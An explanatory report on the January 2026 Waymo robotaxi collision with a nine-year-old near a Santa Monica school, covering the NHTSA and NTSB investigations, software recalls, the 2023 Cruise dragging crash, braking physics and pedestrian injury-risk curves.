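# The Waymo collision with a child near a Santa Monica school, and the federal investigations

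## Waymo's driverless cars and the agencies that investigate them

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a driverless Waymo taxi struck a 9-year-old girl crossing a street near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said in a statement, quoted in the Axios article *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school*, that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

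Two federal agencies are investigating the collision, and neither had published a conclusion by early December 2026. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened a defect case, PE26001, on 28 January and does not appear to have closed it or moved it to a further stage. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which looks for the causes of crashes, gave a preliminary account on 3 March in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) and said all aspects of the crash were still under investigation. Both agencies are also examining Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses.

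### The company and its service

Waymo is the self-driving unit of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Passengers order its cars through a ride-hailing app, and the cars arrive with nobody at the wheel. In October 2026 it had about 4,000 cars. It plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 and will pay for them partly with $5 billion of new debt (Dimauro, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, 2026). Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, put the fleet at 4,000 to 4,500 cars in 15 American metropolitan areas. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities in early September.

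Waymo says little about how many cars it has in each area. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in the Los Angeles area, which includes Santa Monica.

The most reliable figures on Waymo's rides come from the California Public Utilities Commission. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, about 51,000 a day, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). It was Waymo's busiest month there so far. The cars had no passenger for nearly half of their miles. The car in Santa Monica was also empty, because it had just let a passenger out in front of the school.

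Waymo is a large business that still loses money. Investors have valued it at $126 billion, while the Alphabet division that contains it took in $372 million and lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Hong reported in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (2026). Its mileage matters more for safety than its finances do, because even a rare mistake will recur when the cars drive so much. In October 2025 NHTSA put Waymo's driving at roughly two million miles a week, and the total had passed 100 million miles that July. NHTSA applied this reasoning to the first school bus incident it examined and judged it highly likely that similar ones had already happened.

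### What the car does by itself

The car was a 2024 Jaguar I-Pace with the fifth generation of Waymo's automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that do all the driving. Waymo classes the system as Level 4 on a scale from the engineering body SAE International, which runs from 0 (no automation) to 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere). The NTSB summarises Level 4 as a system that handles every part of driving without human intervention, but only within set areas and conditions. No human has to stand ready to take over, so if something fails, the system must bring the car to a safe stop on its own. The driver-assistance features in ordinary cars are mostly Level 2, where a human has to watch the road the whole time.

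Engineers call the permitted areas and conditions the "operational design domain". It can include a map boundary, types of road, weather and hours of the day. Waymo sets the domain within the limits of its permits, so it decides in advance whether its cars drive past a school at drop-off time and how they behave there. The automation level describes who does the driving and where, not how well the car drives.

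The car drives by repeating a loop many times a second. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) scan the surroundings, and the software combines their readings into a model of the scene that includes the position and speed of each object, such as a parked SUV or a pedestrian. A stored map can add details the sensors may miss, such as a speed limit. The software then predicts where each road user is likely to go over the next few seconds, plans a path and speed that avoid those predicted movements and follow the traffic rules, and converts the plan into steering and braking. Cameras and lidar cannot see through a parked SUV, so a child behind one enters the model only when some part of her comes into view. Until then, the car will slow down for her only if its designers have programmed it to assume that somebody may be there or to take more care in that kind of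 place.

Most details of how Waymo has settled these matters are not public. NHTSA has asked how the cars recognise school zones, whether by their location or by road signs, and how they recognise children and groups of children. It has also asked for video of each incident alongside the paths the system predicted and planned. Waymo replied, but the public copy of its letter leaves out the answers.

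Humans still help the cars remotely. Remote assistance, as the NTSB uses the term, is information or advice that a person elsewhere gives to a driverless vehicle. If a car cannot work out how to get past a blocked lane, for example, it can send a request for help, and an agent can look through its cameras and suggest a way round. The car still drives itself, whereas in remote driving a distant human steers and brakes. After the Santa Monica collision, a Waymo agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb. An agent could hardly have prevented the collision, because advice takes time to request, send and act on, and there is almost no time when a child runs out from behind a parked car.

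### A regulator and a crash investigator

NHTSA is part of the US Department of Transportation, and its Office of Defects Investigation looks for safety defects in vehicles. The agency can demand documents and answers from companies under a federal statute, 49 U.S.C. § 30166, as it did in an earlier Waymo case. If it finds a defect, it can seek a recall and eventually order one. It is concerned with the product more than with the single crash. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the notice that opened the present case, lists one incident and one injury but covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles, because all of them run the fifth-generation system. Cars that share software tend to share its faults, while a regulator can learn very little about other human drivers from one driver's lapse near a school.

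The NTSB is an independent agency with no regulatory power. It determines the probable cause of a crash and issues recommendations, which the recipients do not have to follow. But its scope is wider, so it can examine the queue of cars outside the school, the road layout and the crossing guard's position as well as the software. It can address its recommendations to a city, a school district or NHTSA itself.

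The Board also brings in "parties", organisations that supply facts and technical knowledge. In the Santa Monica case these are the city's police department and Waymo. In the Board's separate inquiry into school buses in Austin, Texas, they are the Austin school district and Waymo. The company under investigation helps to gather the facts because nobody else can readily explain what the car's logs mean. The Board keeps the analysis and the finding of cause to itself.

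The two inquiries could easily end differently. NHTSA might find no defect in the software while the NTSB names the car's speed as one of several causes. The NTSB might instead attribute the collision mainly to the street and the parked cars while NHTSA presses for a software change. Only a finding by NHTSA could force Waymo to act.

### How a defect case begins and proceeds

NHTSA learned of the collision from Waymo on the day it happened. The agency's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, requires companies to report a crash if automated driving was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before it. Under the June 2025 version, companies have five days to report the more serious crashes, including any that kills someone, sends someone to hospital or involves a pedestrian. Waymo filed the required report on 28 January, and NHTSA opened its case that day.

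Each of these reports is the company's own description of what happened, which limits its value as evidence. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces one from Los Angeles in September 2026. In it, Waymo says that an SUV crossed three lanes of traffic and hit its car head-on, that it filed the report because someone went to hospital, and that it may correct the account later. The public version omits the street names.

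The order also concerns crashes, so a car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone can easily go unreported. NHTSA's first school bus inquiry followed a video from Atlanta, as the blog Bot Mutiny recounts in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

A case starts with a preliminary evaluation, in which NHTSA sends the company a list of questions, gathers complaints and crash reports, and decides whether there is a possible defect worth pursuing. The agency opened an earlier evaluation of Waymo in May 2024, after reports that its cars had hit gates, chains and parked cars, and has since closed it, as Fox News notes. PE26001 is still at this stage more than ten months after it opened.

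If NHTSA still has a serious concern after the preliminary evaluation, it upgrades the case to an engineering analysis, a longer technical study with tests, inspections and further demands for data. The agency then either closes the case or asks the company to recall the vehicles. If the company refuses, NHTSA can formally decide that a defect exists and order a recall, which the company may contest in court.

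Few cases get that far, because a company can recall its vehicles at any time and must notify NHTSA within five working days of deciding that a safety defect exists. In the school bus case, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2025, and Waymo notified the agency of a recall on 10 December, before the case went further.

### Why software can be recalled

In law, a "recall" refers to a defect and the duty to fix it, whether or not the car has to go to a workshop. A defect is a fault that creates an unreasonable risk to safety, and it can be in software or hardware. Because software drives a driverless car, a tendency to drive wrongly in some situation is a fault in the vehicle. Waymo's filing on the school buses, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes a fault that could cause cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus to set off again while its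 lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

The remedy was a software update. Waymo owns all the recalled vehicles, so it didn't have to trace owners or arrange appointments. Waymo told NHTSA that it finished the update on 17 November 2025, more than three weeks before it filed the recall.

A recall can also come before the repair exists. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis that might drive into construction zones, as Miller reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (2026). Waymo was still developing the new software and restricted freeway driving in the meantime, according to NHTSA's acknowledgement of the recall. In November the California Department of Motor Vehicles ordered the company off the state's freeways after what Waymo called "recent freeway construction zone encounters" on Highway 101, KTVU reported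 in *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

Driving software can be replaced quickly, but checking that the new version works is harder than inspecting a new brake hose. Tests and simulations help, though much of the evidence has to come from how thousands of cars then behave in traffic, in situations that nobody can fully list in advance.

A recall query is an NHTSA investigation into whether an earlier recall fixed a defect. The agency opened one on Waymo's school bus update on 6 November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles. It had found that most of the incidents it knew of happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA closed its original evaluation and replaced it with the query, according to Bot Mutiny. Opening a query does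 not mean the agency has found that the update failed, but it can lead the agency to demand a new or wider recall.

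## The collision and the minutes after it

The NTSB's preliminary report gives the fullest account of the Santa Monica collision. Investigators had video from a surveillance camera at the school and from the Waymo car's cameras. The Board warns that its information may change.

### From the drop-off to the impact

The car had let its passenger out on Pearl Street, at the stop sign in front of Grant Elementary School. It then turned left onto 24th Street and drove north. The weather was clear, the road was dry and it was daylight.

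On the other side of 24th Street, five vehicles were queuing southbound for the stop sign at Pearl Street. The girl was in the last one, behind a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV. She got out by the right rear door, on the side away from the Waymo car's lane, and moved towards the front of her vehicle. Then she crossed quickly mid-block, through the gap behind the Suburban. The road there is a school zone with a 25 mph limit, and she was about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph stretch.

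The Waymo car, driving north, approached the head of that queue first, so the Suburban stood between it and the gap. Because the girl got out through the far-side door, the Waymo car's sensors may have had no view of her doing so. The NTSB has not said when the sensors first detected her.

The car braked from 17 mph and hit her near its front-right headlight. She was crossing from the car's left to its right, so she had already passed most of its front and probably needed only another foot or two to clear it. A small difference in the car's speed, or in when it began to brake, could have determined whether it hit her.

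She fell, then walked to the east kerb. The car kept braking and stopped in its lane almost immediately. The NTSB gave no speed at impact, so Waymo is still the only source for the figure of under 6 mph.

### Where the accounts disagree

Four other accounts date from the first week or so. Platform Aeronaut, a website that tracks robotaxis, has a copy of Waymo's crash report to NHTSA, *Report 30270-13850* (2026). Waymo told the public about the crash in a blog post, *A commitment to transparency and road safety*, which Insurance Journal (2026) dates to late on Wednesday 28 January, five days after the collision. NHTSA's short opening notice, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), has the same date. WHMI (2026), a Michigan radio station, published the Santa Monica police statement in full.

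| Account | Time | The SUV | Injury | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | About 8:30 | In a queue at a stop sign | Minor, no medical transport | Video from the school and the car |
| NHTSA | Drop-off hours | Double-parked | Minor, according to Waymo | Waymo's report for the injury, otherwise none |
| Crash report copied by Platform Aeronaut | 8:28 | In the opposing travel lane | Minor, no hospital stay | None |
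| Blog post by Waymo | None given | "Tall" and stopped | Not mentioned | None |
| Police statement in WHMI | Officers responded at about 8:31 | Not mentioned | None | Preliminary information |

The times in the table from Waymo, the NTSB and the police's own fuller statement all fall within about three minutes of one another, so the time of about 7:40 a.m. that MyNewsLA attributed to a police spokesman, Lt. Lewis Gilmour, is almost certainly a mistake. *Student Involved in Low-Speed Collision with Waymo Autonomous Vehicle*, in the local paper, also gives that time. The MyNewsLA article also wrongly refers to the girl as a boy and quotes Waymo's blog as claiming that the robotaxi "performed exactly as planned", a phrase that is not in the post.

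The disagreement about the SUV matters more because it bears on who was doing something wrong. NHTSA wrote that the girl ran from behind a double-parked SUV and that several other vehicles nearby were double-parked. The NTSB wrote that the SUV, a Suburban, was waiting its turn at a stop sign. Waymo's crash report is closer to the NTSB's account. It describes vehicles stopped in the opposing lane and places the SUV in a travel lane. Axios attributed the double-parking claim to Waymo, but the term appears in neither Waymo's post nor the copy of the crash report, and NHTSA did not name its source.

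A queue that barely moves while children climb out can look much like a row of double-parked cars, which may fully explain the discrepancy. There could also have been double-parked vehicles elsewhere on the street. The video is the better evidence for the Suburban itself. The NTSB also reported that the girl had just got out of a car, which the other four accounts don't mention. Waymo's post described her as a pedestrian who "suddenly entered the roadway".

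The police called the crash a "non-injury collision". A fire crew had examined the girl with a parent present, and nobody reported any injuries. But Waymo told NHTSA that she had reported minor injuries, and the NTSB later wrote the same. Both accounts could be true if she or her parent mentioned the injuries after the fire crew had left, since a bruise can take hours to show. Nobody has published what the injuries were or when she reported them. The account of minor injuries is still better supported, because the NTSB adopted it after weeks of investigation and Waymo had no reason to invent them.

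The police also stressed that the girl had crossed outside the crosswalk and away from the crossing guard. The NTSB's report supports the first point, placing her in the middle of the block. Neither point establishes whether the car should have been ready for her. In March the police were still reviewing the crash, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. The school district told the paper that the student was safe.

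### Waymo's first public account

Waymo published its post on the day it filed the crash report, but only the report mentions injuries. The post also omits the school, the drop-off hour, the other children and the crossing guard, all of which NHTSA listed in its notice. Waymo instead described how soon its system detected "a young pedestrian" and how hard the car braked. It added that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

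Nothing in Waymo's post conflicts with what the NTSB later found. But it would have left readers thinking this was an ordinary street crash in which the technology had worked well, with little idea why a federal agency wanted to investigate. Waymo also described its same-day contact with NHTSA as voluntary, although the Standing General Order required it to report the crash soon afterwards.

Waymo presumably based both of its accounts on the car's cameras and logs, although it did not say so in either. The crash report is short and not very careful. In the report, the car is heading northwest and the SUV is in the "southwestbound" lane, which cannot both be right because they were in opposite lanes of a straight street. The school's camera recorded the crash independently of Waymo, so its footage is especially valuable to the NTSB.

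### The stop, the call and the move

After the impact, the car stayed in the northbound lane while the remote agent in Novi, about 2,000 miles away, called 911. The agent later directed it to the kerb further north on 24th Street, where it stayed until the police arrived. Waymo described the same sequence in its post and added that the car left only when the police cleared it. The company wrote "we called 911" and did not mention that a remote agent had helped to move the car.

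The NTSB has not published when the call was made or when the car moved. If the crash happened at 8:28, as Waymo reported, and officers were there by 8:31, the stop, the call and the move took about three minutes in all. But the police wrote only that officers "responded" at about 8:31, which could mean they set out then, and the car may have stood in the lane for longer.

Waymo has about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). About half work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest work in the Philippines. The American staff include a team trained to respond to collisions, deal with the police and arrange towing. The agent in Novi may well have belonged to this team, though the NTSB does not specify. Senator Edward Markey, who obtained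 these figures from Waymo, has asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's use of remote staff.

It is not entirely clear what the agent did to move the car. Waymo says its remote staff "do not directly control, steer, or drive" the cars. Yet it also told Markey that only the American response team, among its remote staff, could move a stopped vehicle, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. The NTSB's word "directions" suggests that the car did its own steering. The agent might have drawn a path on a screen, or might only have approved a manoeuvre that the software proposed. Investigators need to know what the agent could see if the agent chose the path and the moment, or what the software had detected around the car if the software chose them.

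A human driver could also have got out to check on the girl. None of the five accounts records whether anyone from Waymo spoke to her or her parent.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

NHTSA said in its opening notice that it would investigate Waymo's "post-impact response" but did not explain why. The most likely reason is a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, in which a robotaxi seriously worsened a woman's injuries after it had stopped.

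The woman had entered a crosswalk against the signal at about 9:29 p.m. and was standing in the road, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human driver in a Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph and fled. The impact threw her in front of an empty car from Cruise, the self-driving subsidiary of General Motors. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, reconstructed what happened next in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), using two investigations that Cruise had commissioned.

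The Cruise car hit the woman at 18.6 mph and ran over her with a front wheel, leaving her underneath. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped again 8.8 seconds after the impact because her legs had made a wheel slip, which the system registered as a fault in the car's motion. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

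Cruise had programmed the car to seek a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Pulling out of traffic is often a sensible way to reach one, but it depends on understanding the collision correctly, and Cruise's software had classified a frontal impact as a side impact. Carrier Management (2024) reported that the engineering consultancy Exponent found the software was also wrong about the woman's location and the car's own position. One of the car's cameras had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time, but the software did not identify them as part of a person. Exponent conceded that an alert human driver would have noticed some impact and would not have driven on without checking.

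Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds and could see and hear what had happened, but by then the car was already pulling over. Koopman found no sign that anyone at Cruise called the emergency services. A bystander called them about two minutes after the crash. Koopman concluded that a car should wait briefly for remote help before it moves after a collision, and that nobody should move it until they know where every pedestrian is, including anyone underneath. He also concluded that remote staff should alert the emergency services at once. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, another paper from 2024, goes further and says that waiting for remote confirmation could have avoided the dragging entirely.

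Cruise then handled the aftermath badly. The law firm Quinn Emanuel found, in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed regulators the next day. In the briefings, staff played, or tried to play, a video that showed the dragging, but nobody mentioned it. Connection problems probably spoiled the video in three of the meetings. Quinn Emanuel did not find evidence that staff had set out to mislead anyone. Koopman is warier of both commissioned reports and recommends assuming that they put Cruise in the best possible light. He also notes that Cruise left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA.

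The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023. Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company cut 24% of its workforce. *Rise of the machines*, by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, counts the Cruise crash as one of two that were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down a Level 4 programme.

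The crash also led to a recall of the software in 950 Cruise vehicles. According to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Improperly Respond After a Crash* (2023), a car might wrongly try to move to the side of the road after a crash, which could injure someone or cause a second crash. Cruise, in Autonomous Vehicle International, said a car might pull over "instead of remaining stationary". The recall is a precedent for the Waymo case because it dealt with the car's behaviour after a collision that another driver had set in motion. NHTSA could in principle find a defect in how Waymo's cars respond to a crash even if it found nothing wrong with the braking.

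### How the two cases differ, and what is unknown

Based on the published facts, Waymo's response was much better than Cruise's in San Francisco. The Waymo car stayed where it had stopped while an agent called 911, and moved only after the agent gave it directions. The girl had got up and walked to the kerb, whereas the woman in San Francisco was under the car. The impact was also far slower, if Waymo's figure is right. Waymo mentioned the move to the side of the road in its first public statement, while Cruise showed reporters a video that left out the car dragging the woman.

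In the copy of Waymo's crash report to NHTSA on Platform Aeronaut, the narrative describes the approach, the braking and the contact, but not the stop, the call or the move that followed. This omission matters far less than Cruise's did, since there is no sign that the move hurt anyone, but it meant that NHTSA had to ask what happened after the contact.

Waymo's redacted reply reproduces NHTSA's questions about whether the car detected the collision, when it requested remote help, how long any delay in the connection was and where the help came from. NHTSA also asked how the car left the scene, whether it went straight back into service and whether Waymo took any cars off the road afterwards. The agency requested video up to the end of the "crash event", which it defined to include safety-relevant activity after the collision, such as reaching a stable stop.

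The most important missing detail is how the agent or the software established that moving was safe. The girl had walked to the east kerb, and a northbound car would normally pull over on that side. The car therefore probably moved towards the kerb she was on, though further up the street, and there were other children in the area. The agent may have seen through the cameras that she was well clear, or the software may still have been tracking her. This matters because, in Koopman's account of the Cruise crash, the car's body hid part of the road beside and beneath it from the sensors. Human agents can also make mistakes. The NTSB found that an agent in Novi gave a Waymo car in Austin a wrong answer eleven days before the Santa Monica crash, and the car drove past a stopped school bus.

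A car left in a traffic lane beside a school after a crash can delay an ambulance and force other drivers to steer around it while children are crossing, so there are good reasons to move it. Koopman suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis blocking streets may have influenced Cruise's decision to have its cars pull over so readily. He still thinks a brief wait for remote help is worth the disruption. Waymo's car did wait for an agent, but the NTSB has not reported how long it waited or what the agent checked.

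## Braking from 17 mph to under 6 mph

Neither Waymo nor the NTSB has published how hard the car braked as it slowed from 17 mph to under 6 mph, or over what distance. We can make a fair estimate of both with simple physics by assuming a rate of deceleration, and one useful result is the same whatever rate we assume.

### The braking formula

For a car that slows at a constant rate:

impact speed² = initial speed² − 2 × deceleration × braking distance

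The initial speed is the car's speed when the brakes take hold, and the impact speed is its speed when it touches the child. Deceleration is the speed the car loses each second. The braking distance is how far the car travels from when the brakes take hold until contact, so it excludes any distance the car travels while its software detects the child and triggers the brakes.

If the car slowed at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, it would have gone from 17 mph (7.60 m/s) to 6 mph (2.68 m/s) in (7.60 − 2.68) ÷ 8, or about 0.6 seconds. It would have travelled (7.60² − 2.68²) ÷ (2 × 8), or about 3.2 m, while braking before the impact, which is less than the length of the car.

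Each metre of braking reduces the square of the speed by the same amount, so the speed drops slowly at first and then quickly. In this example, the car slows from 17 mph to 14.5 mph in the first metre, and from about 11 mph to 6 mph in the last metre before contact. It then needs only another 45 cm to stop, which fits the NTSB's finding that it came to rest "almost immediately" after the impact.

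### The starting speed that would have avoided contact

Rearranged, the formula gives 2 × deceleration × braking distance = 17² − 6² = 253, in mph squared. That holds whether the car braked hard over a short distance or more gently over a longer one. A second car that started braking at the same place, and just as hard, would stop exactly at the point of contact if its initial speed were √253, or about 15.9 mph. At any lower speed, it would have stopped before it reached the girl.

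The car was going about 1.1 mph faster than the highest speed from which it could have stopped before reaching the child. At 15 mph, with the same 8 m/s² of braking, it would have stopped about 35 cm short of her. The speed limit had been 15 mph until about 40 feet before the point of impact, but whether the car should still have been going that slowly is a judgment about caution that these calculations can't settle.

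Waymo has used the same physics to argue against speeding. *Past the limit* (2023) assumes that human drivers take 0.7 seconds to react and then brake at 0.6 g, or about 5.9 m/s². A driver going 30 mph stops just short of an object 86 feet away, while a driver going 35 mph hits it at 20.8 mph.

Brakes also take a moment to reach full force, and Waymo's example allows for this. If the brakes in Santa Monica built up to 8 m/s² at the rate in that example, the braking distance would grow from 3.2 m to 4.3 m, but the speed that avoids contact would rise only from 15.9 mph to about 16.1 mph. A delay of 0.2 seconds between detection and braking would have a similar effect, because a slower car covers less road during the delay. The 15.9 mph estimate is therefore slightly cautious.

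### How much later a 14 mph impact means

Waymo says, based on its own model, that an attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. At 8 m/s², a car takes about 1.2 m to slow from 17 mph to 14 mph, and 3.2 m to slow to 6 mph. If both brake equally hard, the difference in impact speed comes entirely from the human driver's brakes taking effect 2 m later, or 0.26 seconds later at 17 mph.

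Other assumptions about the braking change these distances and times, but not by enough to alter the picture.

| Assumed deceleration | Distance from 17 to 6 mph | Time from 17 to 6 mph | Later braking that gives a 14 mph impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 m/s² (0.6 g) | 4.3 m | 0.84 s | 2.7 m, or 0.36 s |
| 8 m/s² | 3.2 m | 0.61 s | 2.0 m, or 0.26 s |
| 10 m/s² | 2.5 m | 0.49 s | 1.6 m, or 0.21 s |

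A driver who began braking at the same point as the Waymo car, but at only about 2.9 m/s², would also hit the child at 14 mph. The 14 mph figure alone therefore does not show whether Waymo's hypothetical driver reacts slowly or brakes gently.

### What the missing data could change

"Under 6 mph" is an upper bound. The lower the actual impact speed, the better the car braked and the closer it came to missing the girl. If it hit her at 5 mph, a starting speed of 16.2 mph would have been low enough to avoid contact. If it hit her at 3 mph, 16.7 mph would have been low enough.

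The deceleration of 8 m/s² is an assumption. NHTSA has asked Waymo for the car's actual deceleration, but Waymo's answer is not public. Waymo also has not published when the car detected the girl. It wrote that its technology detected her "immediately" as she began to emerge, which does not show how soon the brakes took effect.

That gap could matter. The NTSB gives no speed for the girl, but if she ran at 3 m/s (nearly 7 mph), she covered about 1.8 m, close to the width of the car, during 0.6 seconds of braking. She was nearly past the car's front when it hit her, so she would have been roughly level with its left side when the braking began. By then she would already have crossed any space between the Suburban and the Waymo car's path. This rough estimate would change if the car braked more gently or she ran more slowly. The car's logs should record how long she was visible before it braked.

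The 15.9 mph result assumes a person standing still in the car's path, but the child was moving. At 3 m/s, she would have covered the last foot or two to safety in 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. A car that arrived slightly later might have missed her while still moving, so a starting speed a little above 15.9 mph could have been low enough to avoid the collision. A car that had driven more slowly all the way up the street would also have been further back when she stepped out.

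In the 14 mph case, by contrast, the car would have braked a quarter of a second later and reached her about 0.18 seconds sooner, when she had moved half a metre less across its path. It would have hit her at a higher speed, nearer the middle of its front, and probably more squarely.

### Injury risk at 6 mph and 14 mph

A car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so an impact at 14 mph has about 5.4 times the energy of one at 6 mph (14² ÷ 6²). If the Waymo car was going 6 mph at contact, it had lost nearly 88% of the energy it had at 17 mph. A car that slowed only to 14 mph would have lost 32%. Injury risk does not rise in simple proportion to energy, so researchers estimate it from records of real crashes.

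Researchers usually grade injuries on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 1 (minor) to 6, and classify each pedestrian by their worst injury. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024) gives examples of a moderate injury (grade 2), such as a broken bone or concussion, and a serious one (grade 3), such as a broken bone that protrudes from the skin.

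*A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2024) gives the most recent American curves. Monfort and Mueller analyzed 202 crashes in which the front of a vehicle struck a pedestrian aged 16 or over, 149 of them in Michigan and the rest in California, New Jersey and Texas. Investigators had estimated each impact speed from sources such as crash reconstructions and the vehicles' data recorders. Crash databases of this kind contain too many severe crashes, so Monfort and Mueller weighted the cases to match national figures. They then fitted a logistic curve that estimates the probability of injury from the impact speed, the height of the vehicle's front end, and the pedestrian's age and sex.

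For an average pedestrian and vehicle in the sample, the formula gives a 3% risk of serious or fatal injury at 6 mph and 9% at 14 mph. The risk of at least a moderate injury is 11% at 6 mph and 27% at 14 mph. The risk of death is well under 1% at either speed.

Campolettano, Scanlon and Victor, who work for Waymo, used a curve based on other researchers' study of German crashes in *Representative Pedestrian Collision Injury Risk Distributions for a Dense-Urban US ODD*. The estimated risk of serious injury is almost the same at 6 mph and a little lower at 14 mph. The risk of at least a moderate injury is higher, at 22% at 6 mph and 38% at 14 mph. The German records include only pedestrians with a suspected injury, which probably inflates the estimated risk at low speeds.

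| Source of the curve | Pedestrians | Serious or worse at 6 mph | Serious or worse at 14 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monfort and Mueller | US, aged 16 and over | 3% | 9% |
| German data in Campolettano and colleagues | Germany, aged 15 and over | 2.8% | 6.8% |
| Haus and Gabler (2019), in *Development of an Injury Risk Curve for Child Pedestrians in the U.S* | US, under 15 | 3% | 11% |

Slowing to 6 mph instead of 14 mph therefore cuts the risk of serious injury by roughly 60% to 70%. That is a large benefit, though most pedestrians would escape serious injury at either speed. Road safety researchers often call an impact speed "safe" if the risk of serious injury is no more than 10%, and Monfort and Mueller put that limit at about 15 mph. The girl's minor injuries are weak evidence for Waymo's figure for the impact speed. On the American adult curve, 89% of people hit at 6 mph and 73% of people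 hit at 14 mph would have no more than a minor injury.

The estimates for 6 mph are less certain than those for 14 mph. The middle half of the impacts in Monfort and Mueller's sample were between about 12 mph and 38 mph, so the estimates at low speeds depend on relatively few cases and on the shape they chose for the curve. The curves also describe frontal impacts in general, whereas the Waymo car hit the girl near one of its corners.

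Campolettano and colleagues had better evidence on slow impacts. They searched about 66 million miles of driving in Los Angeles by vehicles with dashboard cameras and found 42 collisions with pedestrians, more than half of them below 10 mph. From the video, they estimated a 10% chance of a knockdown at 2.8 mph. Every pedestrian hit at more than 10 mph was knocked down. They expected most injuries in the slower knockdowns to come from hitting the ground rather than the car. They cited a French review of 100 collisions, which found that the ground caused injury in more than half of those below 18.6 mph. The girl in Santa Monica fell, so the road could have caused her injuries.

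Without any braking, the car would have hit her at 17 mph. *Impact speed and a pedestrian's risk of severe injury or death* (2013), which uses American crashes from 1994 to 1998, puts the risk of a grade 4 injury or worse at 10% at almost exactly that speed. The newer American curve indicates less danger, since its risk of about 13% also includes grade 3 injuries.

### Whether the curves hold for children

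Monfort and Mueller deliberately excluded anyone aged 15 or younger. The front edge of the hood averaged 85 cm high in their sample, which is above a typical nine-year-old's hips, so the same car strikes a child higher on the body than it strikes an adult.

Haus and Gabler did study children, using American crashes from the 1990s. They had usable records for 93 children under 15, of whom 23 had serious or fatal injuries. From these they fitted a risk curve based on impact speed and the child's height. The figures in the table are for a child 138 cm tall, about the average for a ten-year-old. They found no significant difference between that child's risk and a 30-year-old's, but 93 cases are too few to rule out a real difference. They also warned that the vehicles were old and that children may be more prone to head injuries.

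A larger study, *Passenger and heavy vehicle collisions with pedestrians* by Schubert, Babisch and colleagues, found that children were at higher risk of injury than young adults. It analysed 2,524 frontal strikes by passenger vehicles in Germany, and Waymo researchers co-wrote it. Its result deserves more weight than Haus and Gabler's, who found no significant difference in a small sample, though German cars tend to be lower than American ones.

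The adult figures may still be about right for the girl, because the average pedestrian in Monfort and Mueller's sample was 42 and risk rises with age. For a 20-year-old, their formula gives a risk of only about 1.6% at 6 mph and 5% at 14 mph. A child could be at greater risk than a 20-year-old and still be close to the sample's average.

The risk may be higher for very small children. *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children* reports tests in which a service robot and a personal mobility device hit the chest of a 15 kg dummy. At 6.9 mph, the estimated probability of serious chest injury was between 32% and 51%, far above anything in the crash curves at that speed. At 3.4 mph, the tests found no significant risk. These percentages do not apply to the girl, because a nine-year-old typically weighs about twice as much as the dummy and a car's front has a different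 shape. But they suggest that a chest impact at about 6 mph could seriously injure a toddler.

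## Waymo's claim that a human would have hit the child at 14 mph

In a post five days after the collision, Waymo wrote that, according to its "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. It called its car's lower speed "a demonstration of the material safety benefit of the Waymo Driver", its name for its ADS. The post did not name the model or give its inputs, and Waymo does not appear to have named it publicly since.

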